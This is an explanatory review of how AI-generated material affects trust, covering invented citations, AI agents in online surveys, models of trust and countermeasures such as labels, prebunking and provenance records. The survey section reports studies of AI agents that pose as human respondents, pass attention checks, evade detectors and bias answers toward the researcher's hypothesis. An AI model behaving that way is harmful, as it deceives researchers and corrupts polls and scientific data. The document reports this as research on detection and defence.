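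Both audits covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but their estimates differ widely. Zhao and colleagues put the excess there at 0.27 percent of references in August 2025, which is roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers, assuming about 51 references per paper. Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 per 100 papers at the end of 2025, less than a twentieth as many.

The audits' different methods probably explain much of the gap between their estimates. A program that starts from the record a reference points to may miss invented references that don't point to any record. The other method could overcount if authors have also begun citing more real works that databases lack. The total is therefore very uncertain, but both audits found that the steep rise began in mid-2024. That timing fits AI use better than a slow decline in authors' care, although Topaz and colleagues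 note that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, may have contributed.

Smaller audits found the same recent growth in other fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references by hand, including one that gave a real paper's title but got every author wrong.

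Existing checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology papers from preprint to journal and found that 85 percent of the suspect references remained in the published versions, though some of these may have been real works. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

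An invented reference suggests that nobody checked a paper's text carefully, though it does not make the paper's own results false. The papers that arXiv rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those it accepted. But the problem extends beyond a few worthless papers that readers could learn to avoid. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references grew far more than the share in which at least half were unmatched.

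Invented references could also spread if authors copy them from one another. The audit by Zhao and colleagues would tend to miss the widely copied ones, because it counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited it.

### Are chatbots answering the surveys?

Much of the research in psychology, political science and public health depends on online surveys. Companies recruit anonymous people, called panelists, to answer them and pay them a small sum per survey. Reviewers cannot look up these panelists the way they can look up a reference.

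Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. He gave it 20 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots, and repeated each one with 300 different characters. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people."

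Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers could have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so the leads were between about 0.6 and 3 percentage points. Leads that small were within the polls' sampling error, so a careful reader would not have relied on them even without fake answers.

Westwood's more worrying result is that, in experiments, the agent often guessed the researcher's hypothesis and tended to give answers that confirmed it. In an earlier study, 50 percent of people supported a military strike on a non-democracy and 41 percent supported one on a democracy, a gap of 9 points. The agent's answers gave 57 and 23 percent, a gap of 34 points. If such agents made up 10 percent of a sample, the measured gap would grow from 9 points to 11.5. If they made up 1 percent, it would grow only to about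 9.3. The harm therefore depends on how common these agents are, which Westwood did not claim to know.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood demonstrated a capability that others have mistaken for a widespread problem. They distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that operate in a company's survey panel without human help. The last kind would need a credible account and would have to avoid looking suspicious across many surveys. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this. To save time, he generated most of the answers directly instead of having the agent fill in a live survey.

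The reply also criticizes Westwood for withholding his code, though he published most of it and kept back only the part that submits answers, to prevent misuse. The reply's authors declare that one of them works for Prolific, a large survey company, and that another used to advise it. They posted the reply online after the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected it in May 2026.

Two studies in 2026 tried to measure how common AI agents are in online surveys. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee who co-wrote the reply, led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Prolific paid for the study and built its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined to take part and objects that outsiders cannot test the detector. Nine university researchers wrote the second study, *Estimating the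 threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best separated the two groups.

| | Gordon's study | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Online respondents | 5,200 | 893 |
| Known humans wrongly flagged | 0 of 124 | 2.4% of 211 |
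| Flagged on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 11–16% | 41.0% |
| Flagged on other platforms | 1% or less | 6.0% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
| Detector | Closed, built by Prolific | Methods and data published |

The results conflict less than they appear to in the table. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk, Amazon's service for hiring people to do small online tasks, was by far the worst. Prolific did well even in the study it had no part in, where its rate could not be distinguished from that of people tested in person. Some of the remaining difference is probably because the tests detect different things. Gordon's detector is designed to find agents, but people who paste in text could also fail some of the tests used by Zhang's team.

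Pasting in answers is common in online studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9 percent gave answers they could not have typed themselves. It estimates that such answers could shrink measured effects by 10 percent, whereas AI agents that guess the hypothesis would inflate them. Current evidence suggests that, on the better platforms, participants who get help from chatbots are a bigger problem than agents that replace participants.

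Neither study can count agents that its tests miss, so Zhang's team invited experts to build agents that could pass. Those who had not seen the survey failed every time. One who knew the tests in advance succeeded, but the agent cost $6.23 per survey, for which a participant earned $1. Westwood had put the cost of his own agent at about five cents. For now, an agent good enough to pass these tests would lose money, but that would not stop someone who wanted to bias a poll rather than profit from it. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, reports that the survey company CloudResearch has started to detect autonomous agents, in less than 0.1 percent of its traffic, and expects them to get cheaper.

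Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are much more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian foot care survey for which researchers expected around 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 a week later, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

Researchers can also suspect bots where there are none. In 2026, one group suggested that bots might have entered its data from Prolific, because response times showed odd patterns. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the group accepts a critic's demonstration that those patterns were not enough to show that bots had taken part, but maintains that bots could do such experiments.

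### Does the public trust scientists less?

Few people outside universities will have heard of these disputes. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest survey of public trust, covering 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023. In most countries, most people trusted scientists, and the average trust score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey came before the steep rise in invented references, so it provides a baseline for later comparisons but does not test AI's effect.

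Trust in scientists had already changed for other reasons. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* reports that it fell during the COVID-19 pandemic in several countries, including France, Italy and the United States. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, then rose to 76 percent a year later. Invented references were multiplying in 2024, but these polls provide no evidence that the public had noticed.

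People might trust science less if they noticed AI-generated research. The closest precedent is the replication crisis, which began in the 2010s when psychologists repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results. Anvari and Lakens (2018), in *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science*, told some of 1,129 participants about these failures. Those participants trusted past research in psychology less than a control group did. Telling participants about reforms as well did not restore their trust, and those participants also trusted future research less than the control group did.

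Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No Replication, No Trust?*, likewise found that learning about failed replications lowered trust in psychology. They then tried to repair it by describing new transparency rules, explaining why replications fail, or reporting that replication rates had recovered. None of these had a detectable effect, though the samples were too small to rule out modest effects. The experiments measured only immediate reactions, but they suggest that scientists should not expect announcing reforms to undo the harm.

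### Overload or a spiral?

The evidence from journals mostly shows overload. Editors have more papers to read and find fewer good ones among them, but they can still tell good papers from bad and still trust the ones they accept. A collapse like the one in the small model would require honest contributors to leave. Submissions with little or no AI writing have fallen at *Organization Science*, but probably because authors have started using AI, not because they have stopped submitting.

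Overload could still reinforce itself without any distrust. In the earlier example, a paper that takes 5 days to write is worth submitting if its chance of acceptance is above 5 percent. Suppose that weak papers have a 4 percent chance when editors are careful and a 6 percent chance when editors are too busy to read closely. Once editors are that busy, weak papers become worth submitting, which makes the editors even busier. Gartenberg and colleagues fear a related outcome, in which the best reviewers and editors withdraw from exhausting volunteer work and leave AI to review papers written by AI. So far the journal has been able to recruit more editors, but it cannot keep doubling their number.

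Distrust has also appeared in survey research, but so far it is limited to particular platforms. Researchers can tell platforms apart, and they are now advised to choose better ones or pay for in-person interviews, where, as *Public opinion trends in American society* points out, fake respondents are hardly a concern. Mechanical Turk has come closest to a collapse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, researchers had come to favour platforms with better quality controls. Mechanical Turk then announced that it would stop accepting new customers from the end of July 2026. AI agents were probably not the main cause, since the platform had a bot problem long before them, and Gordon's team thought most of the fakes it found there were bots of the older kind.

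Journals could look for early signs of a spiral in records they already keep. In the model, a spiral depends on honest contributors leaving. Journals would have evidence of this if experienced reviewers increasingly declined invitations, did so most at the journals with the most AI-written submissions, and gave those submissions as the reason. Survey companies could check whether reliable panelists quit after tests wrongly flag them as machines.

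## Which rules restore agreement in the models?

Communities in the models fail to agree on the truth for different reasons, so a rule that helps one can harm another. Doctors who ignore colleagues' accurate results would do better to trust more, but those surrounded by liars should be more selective. If honest sources have already left, changing how people interpret the remaining reports will not be enough.

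### A minimum level of trust

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, division lasts only if agents give some reports no weight at all, which happens once two agents' beliefs are far enough apart. The most direct remedy is to set a minimum level of trust, so that an agent gives every colleague's report at least a small fraction, w, of its full weight, however much they disagree. Good evidence then continues to shift the doubters' beliefs, so no split is permanent.

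Disagreement can still last a long time. In an earlier example, a doubter's credence that drug B is better stalled at 0.27 because he ignored an optimistic colleague. Suppose she treats ten patients every round and six recover each time. If he fully trusted her, his credence would pass 0.5 after two rounds, and he would start testing B himself. This takes 24 rounds if his trust has a floor of 5 percent, and 118 if the floor is 1 percent. A very low floor therefore changes little in practice, as O'Connor and Weatherall found when they tried a rule under which trust never quite reached zero.

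A high floor carries a different risk, because people who influence one another strongly can agree on a mistake. Bontemps and Banerjee (2026), in *Learning Whom to Trust*, simulated agents who repeatedly choose between two options, learn from the rewards and give more weight to neighbours who decide confidently. With little influence, groups learned slowly and often had not settled by the end of the simulation. Moderate influence helped them correct mistakes faster. Strong influence could lock a group into the wrong answer, because confident early mistakes spread before experience corrected them.

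They also calculated how much influence is too much. A small lean that the whole group shares begins to grow by itself when the weight on neighbours' choices exceeds

λ* = σ² / (β × a × C₀)

Here σ is the amount of noise in an agent's decisions, β is how strongly she responds to a difference between the options, a is how much evidence she needs before deciding, and C₀ is her confidence when she sees no difference. If undecided people sound twice as confident, the group can tolerate only half as much influence.

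A difference between two communities grows 1 − 2Γ times as fast as a lean they share, where Γ measures how much influence crosses from one to the other. At Γ = 0.25, it grows half as fast. More contact therefore reduces division, but in the simulations it also let confident errors spread from one community to the other.

### Evidence that people can check for themselves

Distrust of a colleague matters less if people can check her results without relying on her, for instance by inspecting patient records or repeating the analysis. Under the trust rule, listeners discount a result when they disagree with the person who reported it. A check replaces that discount with a fixed probability, q, that the result is real, whoever reported it. If a listener gave the result probability p before hearing of it, she moves (q − p) / (1 − p) of the way to the credence she would have under full trust.

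In the earlier example, the doubter's credence rose only from 0.2 to 0.27 when he heard of seven recoveries among ten patients. If a check had made him 95 percent sure that the result was real, his credence would have risen to 0.54 and he would have begun testing B, even if his opinion of his colleague had not improved.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a computer science paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, shows how much difference such checks can make. It describes generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. If the messages are oral, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the group, so one traitor among three generals can prevent agreement. If a lieutenant hears from his commander that they will attack, but hears from the other lieutenant that the commander ordered a retreat, he cannot tell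 which of them is lying.

If the orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, the other lieutenant cannot invent an order. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* shows that unforgeable written messages make the problem solvable for any number of traitors. But signatures only prove who sent a message. A fabricated drug trial can carry a genuine signature, so doctors also need some way to check the trial.

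Even perfect checks leave people free to withhold evidence. *Verifiable Communication on Networks* (Gieczewski, 2021) models biased people who cannot lie but can pretend to know nothing. In the model, some people never learn the truth unless many are informed at the start. When people also consider how far their information might travel, the population splits into like-minded groups that do not communicate with one another.

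The propagandist in the model by Weatherall and colleagues would also pass every check, because he shares only real studies. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that policy makers need a complete, unbiased sample of the evidence. A public list of every study that scientists begin would help, because a reader could see that he had shared only five of twenty studies.

Running fewer, larger studies would also weaken him, even if the total number of patients stayed the same. If B works 55 percent of the time and scientists can treat 100 patients per round, ten studies of ten patients produce an average of 2.6 misleading results, while two studies of 50 produce about 0.4. But fewer teams can then take part, and each check takes time that a doctor could spend on patients.

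### Learning from a track record

People who cannot check a report may still know something about its source. *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds one permanently biased agent to a community of honest scientists. As O'Connor and Weatherall describe it, this agent tests only the worse treatment, gets an artificially high success rate, and prevents the community from converging on the truth.

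Holman and Bruner then let the scientists learn whom to trust. Each scientist gives every colleague a weight. When a colleague reports a result, she uses a statistical test to measure how surprising that result would be if her current beliefs were right. If it would be very surprising, she lowers that colleague's weight. This greatly improved the scientists' beliefs.

The method works better when studies are large. Suppose everyone expects treatment A to work half the time, and a biased source reports a 70 percent success rate. In a study of ten patients, at least seven would recover by chance about 17 percent of the time, so the report attracts little suspicion. In a study of 100 patients, at least 70 would recover by chance about once in 25,000 times. Holman and Bruner also found that honest scientists did best when they were highly connected to one another, whereas Zollman's honest communities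 sometimes did better with fewer links.

The weakness of this rule is that each scientist judges her colleagues by her own beliefs. A scientist already misled by the biased agent will find that agent's results plausible and honest results surprising. Some simulated scientists ended up under the agent's influence, which is a form of polarization.

Judging agents by their record on settled questions avoids that circularity. In *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013), agents learn the truth about each topic after discussing it, then give more weight to those whose opinions were close to it. This rule would suit weather forecasts better than claims about a drug's effects in thirty years.

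Judging sources on easy questions also helps. In the earlier calculation, B was barely better than A, so catching a colleague who reverses her results took reports on about 374,000 patients. If B worked 60 percent of the time, reports on about 37 would be enough.

Discussing more subjects can protect people for a similar reason. In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026), ordinary agents who also talked about other topics consistently formed a low opinion of a manipulator within the first third of the simulation. The other conversations let them build knowledge and trust among themselves. But in densely connected networks, the extra topics sometimes increased polarization, because agents came to disagree about one another. Weatherall and O'Connor found that extra subjects spread distrust when agents treated every disagreement as a reason to distrust each other. Discussing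 more subjects therefore helps only if it gives people better information about who is reliable.

### How a biased source can adapt

Once people judge sources by their track records, deceivers have a reason to build good ones. They can report accurately on easy questions, where others would quickly catch a lie, and lie only on hard ones. They can also switch to sharing real studies that happen to favour their side, so checking each study would reveal nothing odd.

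O'Connor and Weatherall suggest looking instead for sources whose evidence persistently differs from everyone else's. If 26 percent of honest studies are discouraging, as in the propagandist example, an honest source would produce five discouraging studies in a row only about once in 800 times. But an operator with many AI personas could publish each study under a different name, so that no persona has a record long enough to test. Judging sources by their track records therefore works only if starting again under a new name is difficult or expensive. This also makes it harder for new honest sources to start, because they have no record either.

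A funder can bias a field even if all its scientists are honest. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by industrial selection* that this can happen when scientists use different methods and the profession rewards merit. Industry can fund those whose methods already tend to favour its products, and the extra money helps them build impressive careers honestly. Holman and Bruner add that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. One likely reason is that a funder who rewards past success would give more money to the scientists industry had already helped.

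### Protecting the most connected sources

A few unreliable members in central positions did a lot of damage in the simulated email network. Ball and colleagues therefore suggest that measures aimed at such sources could improve what a whole community hears. Targeting them makes sense when there are too many sources to check. A source that reaches 10,000 people and has a 1 percent chance of passing on a false report will mislead as many people on average as a source that reaches 100 and is certain to pass one on. A checker with time for only one of the two should also consider how much a check would reduce the risk from each.

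Protecting central sources can also make their remaining mistakes more harmful, if people trust the sources more because they have been checked. Bala and Goyal's "royal family" misled an entire population with honest but unlucky results, which no check for fraud would have caught. Whoever chooses the protected sources also gains power over what the community hears. A safer version would check central sources more carefully without asking people to stop listening to other sources.

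### Deposits on claims

Another way to discourage false reports is to make them expensive. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who publish a factual claim could stake money on it, called a veracity bond. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it by staking the same amount. A randomly chosen jury then examines the evidence and votes. The loser's money is split between the winner, the jurors and the operator of the scheme. If nobody successfully challenges the claim in time, the publisher gets the bond back.

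Like Akerlof's guarantees, a bond lets people judge a claim on its own rather than by the average claim. To deter lying, the bond must exceed the profit from a lie divided by the chance of losing the bond. If a false story earns £1,000 and one in ten such stories loses a challenge, the bond must exceed £10,000. A large newspaper could afford that, but a freelance reporter might be unable to. If juries wrongly ruled against 1 percent of her claims, she would also lose an average of £100 per claim, before counting anything she won from failed challenges.

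Challengers also take a risk. If the winner receives 70 percent of the loser's bond, a challenge is profitable on average only when its chance of success is above 1 / 1.7, or 59 percent. People would therefore leave many doubtful claims unchallenged, especially since gathering evidence takes work. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that an unchallenged claim is not necessarily true.

Random selection makes it hard for a small group to control the jury. Barbosa and colleagues calculate that if 10 percent of potential jurors conspire, they have less than a 0.2 percent chance of winning a majority on a jury of 21. A widely shared mistake is harder to guard against. If 60 percent of potential jurors believe a falsehood and vote accordingly, a jury of 21 will support it about 83 percent of the time, and a jury of 43 about 91 percent. In a divided community, deposits could punish the minority.

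The proposal also depends on stopping people from joining juries under several fake identities, and Barbosa and colleagues warn that the proposal may favour wealthy publishers. They describe it as exploratory, so the case for it rests on expected incentives rather than results from a working system.

### Filters and false alarms

A filter removes synthetic material, but it will also remove some honest material by mistake. The small model of honest sources leaving shows how much each matters. Take the version with a tipping point, in which honest supply is T², where T is trust and a is the amount of synthetic material. If a filter removes a share x of synthetic items and a share y of honest ones, trust in the next round is

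new T = (1 − y)T² / ((1 − y)T² + (1 − x)a)

Dividing the top and bottom by 1 − y shows that the filter has the same effect as changing a to

a × (1 − x) / (1 − y)

This is smaller than a only if x is greater than y, so a filter that removes honest and synthetic items at the same rate does not increase trust, however much it removes.

At a = 0.3, the model has no stable level of trust above zero. If a filter removes half of the synthetic items and a tenth of the honest ones, the effective amount of synthetic material falls to 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.167. That is below the tipping point of 0.25, so trust can stabilize at about 0.79.

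A filter's mistakes do more harm if they discourage honest sources. Suppose sources care about their chance of getting past the filter as well as about trust, so that honest supply is (T × (1 − y))². The effective amount of synthetic material then becomes a × (1 − x) / (1 − y)³. If the filter wrongly removes a fifth of honest items instead of a tenth, the simpler formula gives 0.19 and trust of 0.75, but this one gives 0.29, and trust collapses. An operator who counts only the fakes removed could therefore judge the filter a success even as it drives honest sources away.

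Forgers may also respond. If they double their output, the filter that removes half of it leaves as much synthetic material as before.

### Restarting a community after a collapse

Filtering alone cannot revive a community that has already collapsed. With the first filter, something else must push trust above a threshold of about 0.21 before enough honest sources return to raise it to 0.79.

Temporary funding for honest work could provide that lift. Suppose that in each of four rounds, a public fund pays for extra honest material equal to 2 percent of the most that honest sources could produce.

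| Measure in a collapsed community (a = 0.3) | Trust when the four rounds end | Trust in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 0 | 0 |
| Support only | 0.08 | 0 |
| Filter and support | 0.28 | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the paid material is lost among the fakes, and trust returns to zero when the money stops. With the filter, trust rises above the threshold, and enough unpaid sources return for the recovery to continue. The amounts are illustrative, but combining payment with a filter matters whenever a collapse has this form.

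*Overcoming Adverse Selection* (Tirole, 2011) models a similar problem in financial markets, where firms must sell old assets to pay for new projects. Buyers cannot tell good assets from bad, so trade can stop, as in Akerlof's market. Suppose asset values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each firm needs 0.5 for a project that would bring a net gain of 0.3. At a price of 0.5, firms will sell assets worth up to 0.8. The average asset on offer is then worth 0.4, so nobody will pay 0.5. If the government buys the assets worth less than 0.2, the average value of the rest rises to 0.5 and private buyers return.

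The government loses money, because it pays 0.5 for assets worth 0.1 on average. Tirole also finds that the prospect of a rescue always weakens the incentive to create good assets. Both problems have parallels in a market for information. Buying up fakes would reward people for making them, so any payments should go to honest sources, which somebody would have to identify. News outlets that expected support after a collapse might also spend less on preventing one.

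### Where the remedies conflict

A trust floor helps honest people who disagree, but it also protects liars. In *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies and opponents* (2023), 99 persuadable agents tried to learn the bias of a coin from repeated tosses and from one another. They agreed among themselves within about ten steps, but a single partisan who never changed his mind kept them wavering indefinitely between the truth and his view. In *Public and private beliefs under disinformation in social networks* (2023), one conspirator in a fully connected network of 100 also prevented full consensus on the truth.

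Coordinated accounts make this worse. With a floor of 5 percent, 20 fake accounts that each send a false report move an undecided agent almost as far as one fully trusted colleague would. The operator could get around a lower floor by creating more accounts, and the lower floor would also make honest disagreements last longer.

The floor could apply to each person instead of each account, and people could lose it if a check showed that they had invented evidence. A doctor would then have to keep listening to colleagues who disagreed with her, but not to a proven forger. However, somebody would have to verify who was behind each account, which could silence honest people who need to stay anonymous. This rule would also miss a propagandist who shared only real studies.

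Restoring trust may not reunite a divided community either. In *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, the overall level of trust depends mainly on how strongly credible material repairs it and misinformation harms it. Whether the community splits depends mainly on whether people replace contacts who differ from them with similar ones. The model's settings do not come from data, but its simulated communities polarized at many levels of trust. A filter could therefore raise trust and still leave two separate camps, and a trust floor would not help people who never receive the other camp's reports.

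## Which countermeasures work in practice?

A good countermeasure reduces belief in false items without reducing belief in true ones, but few experiments have measured both effects. Measures that address a particular claim have the best evidence so far. Measures that only reveal how an item was made can change belief in items they should not affect.

### Labels on AI-made content

Labels reduce belief in misleading AI-made images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be AI-made and misleading. People who saw a label believed the post's claim less than people who saw none, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

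How much a label lowered belief depended on its wording. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label describing the content as manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, the label with the largest effect (0.34) said that the image was made by AI and could mislead people. The plain AI label barely affected whether people said they would share the post.

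These experiments used only misleading images, so they did not test how labels affect judgments of true claims. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. Those who saw the note rated the text 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did, and were slightly less interested in the policy.

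The label had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation, so there was no sign that it made people more distrustful in general. It lowered the accuracy rating by roughly 0.08 points among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with 0.24 among the rest. Such labels may therefore reduce perceived accuracy less as people become more familiar with AI.

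### What does a missing label suggest?

The best test so far is *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,354 people judged true and false claims in news posts with either AI-made or human-made images. Labelling the AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims that accompanied them. But it also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

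People seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that the claim was true. Wittenberg and colleagues had warned of this risk, which they call "implied authenticity". Better detection would not remove it, because a real photograph of an old flood captioned as yesterday's should carry no AI label even though the claim is false.

Many AI-made items have no label. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They uploaded material made with ten popular AI tools and carrying standard signals of its origin, and the platforms labelled 61 percent of it. The deepfakes that experts identified among posts on risky subjects had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33 percent of them.

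Suppose that a fifth of the images in a feed are deepfakes and the platform labels a third of them. About 14 percent of the unlabelled images are then deepfakes. A viewer who assumes that the platform labels 95 percent of deepfakes would estimate that only about 1 percent are, so she would trust unlabelled images far too much.

Platforms can also mislabel human work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal these mistakes. In the small model of honest sources leaving, a filter's false alarms could do more harm than its correct detections did good. A wrong label is milder than removal, but a photographer who repeatedly gets one and cannot appeal has a reason to stop posting.

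### Lessons in spotting fakes

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One lesson described common errors in AI-made images, such as merged fingers and missing shadows. Another added an example picture of each error. Participants then judged ten fake and five real images.

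The illustrated lesson raised the share of fakes that people recognised by 13 percentage points, and the text-only lesson by 7.5. A game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work had no significant effect.

The lessons may have reduced trust in real images, although Geissler and colleagues conclude that they preserved it. People who took the illustrated lesson correctly recognised 80 percent of real images, compared with 84 percent in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the true fall could also be as large as nine percentage points. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the measured averages to feeds with different shares of fakes.

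| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | Correct overall if half are fake | Correct overall if 5% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 82.8% |
| Text only | 68.8% | 83.0% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| Text and pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

If the measured averages are right, the illustrated lesson improves overall accuracy only where more than about 23 percent of images are fake, and the text-only lesson only where more than about 12 percent are. Someone who checks suspicious pictures for a newspaper might benefit from either lesson, while an ordinary reader might become slightly less accurate.

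The benefit seems to fade. Two weeks later, both groups still recognised about 5 points more fakes than the control group, but the differences could have been due to chance. Better image generators will also make fewer of the errors these lessons teach people to look for.

### Warnings about specific rumours

Officials can warn people about a particular false claim before they hear it, rather than teaching them to spot fakes in general. Researchers call this prebunking. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 US presidential election. Some read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot that refuted rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. A control group got similar material on another subject. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted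 the rumours.

The warnings lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was still 0.20 points in a second survey after the election. The warnings also increased confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but by the second survey that gain was too small to distinguish from chance. By then people knew who had won, which had changed Republicans' confidence far more than the warnings did.

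The warnings also reduced belief in the rumours they did not mention, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 later. People may have become more resistant to false claims in general, or more doubtful of any report of a problem with elections. Their confidence in the count increased, which suggests that they were not simply doubting everything. A clearer test would check whether people who had received the warning still believed a true report of an error in the voter rolls.

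These effects are small, and the method requires someone to predict the rumour. That is easier for elections, where similar claims recur, than for a fabricated video of an event nobody expected.

### Can a chatbot correct false beliefs?

Chatbots can produce much larger changes. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans, in which participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and an AI then argued against it. They rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average starting rating was about 81.

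| What the AI did | Experiment | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argued with evidence in a conversation | First | 10.9 points |
| The same, after telling people it would try to persuade them | First | 9.1 points |
| Informed people without trying to persuade them | First | 11.6 points |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | First | 3.8 points |
| Argued with evidence in a conversation | Second | 14.6 points |
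| Sent one tailored message | Second | 11.8 points |
| Talked about something unrelated | Second | 1.4 points |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, which suggests that facts can persuade believers. In the second experiment, 23 percent of those who initially leaned towards the theory leaned against it after the full conversation. An earlier study by the same team found that such effects lasted at least two months.

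The experiments did not measure whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones. An AI could also be instructed to argue against true claims, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that false claims can persuade people too. A chatbot's usefulness for correcting false beliefs therefore depends on who instructs it and how accurate it is.

A chatbot's ability to correct misconceptions also depends on whether people think it is politically biased against them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception discussed it with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists share. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among participants who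 first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and that the head of OpenAI had political ties to that party. A general warning that AI can be biased made no detectable difference.

Participants who received the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing harder than the control group. In Costello's experiments, people with little trust in AI still changed their minds considerably, so suspicion of political hostility may matter more than general doubts about the technology.

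This distrust weakened the correction's effect but did not eliminate it, and the distrust might reinforce itself. People who received the warning were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their views again, and they trusted chatbots slightly less. If that lasted, they would hear fewer corrections in future. The researchers could not test this because they questioned participants only once.

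Warnings that a chatbot is biased could also divide a community. In the experiment, Democrats and Republicans were both warned of a bias against their own side. If only one party's leaders attacked a chatbot, their supporters would discount its corrections while their opponents kept accepting them. If the accusation were true, discounting the corrections would protect people, so the remedy is better evidence about the chatbot's accuracy rather than a campaign to make people trust it.

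### Signed records of a file's origin

A provenance record gives people evidence about a particular file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When someone takes a photograph, a camera that supports the standard calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, stores it with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing software can add its own signed entries. Anyone can check the signatures against a list of trusted certificates and recalculate the fingerprint, which will no longer match if somebody has changed the file without recording the change.

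A C2PA record shows where a file came from, but not whether it is truthful. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing a fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) describes C2PA as offering "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity".

People can also remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms may lose the record when they convert an uploaded file to another format. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the standard, but the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip such signals after upload. A hidden watermark in the pixels is harder to remove by accident, although editing can still make it undetectable.

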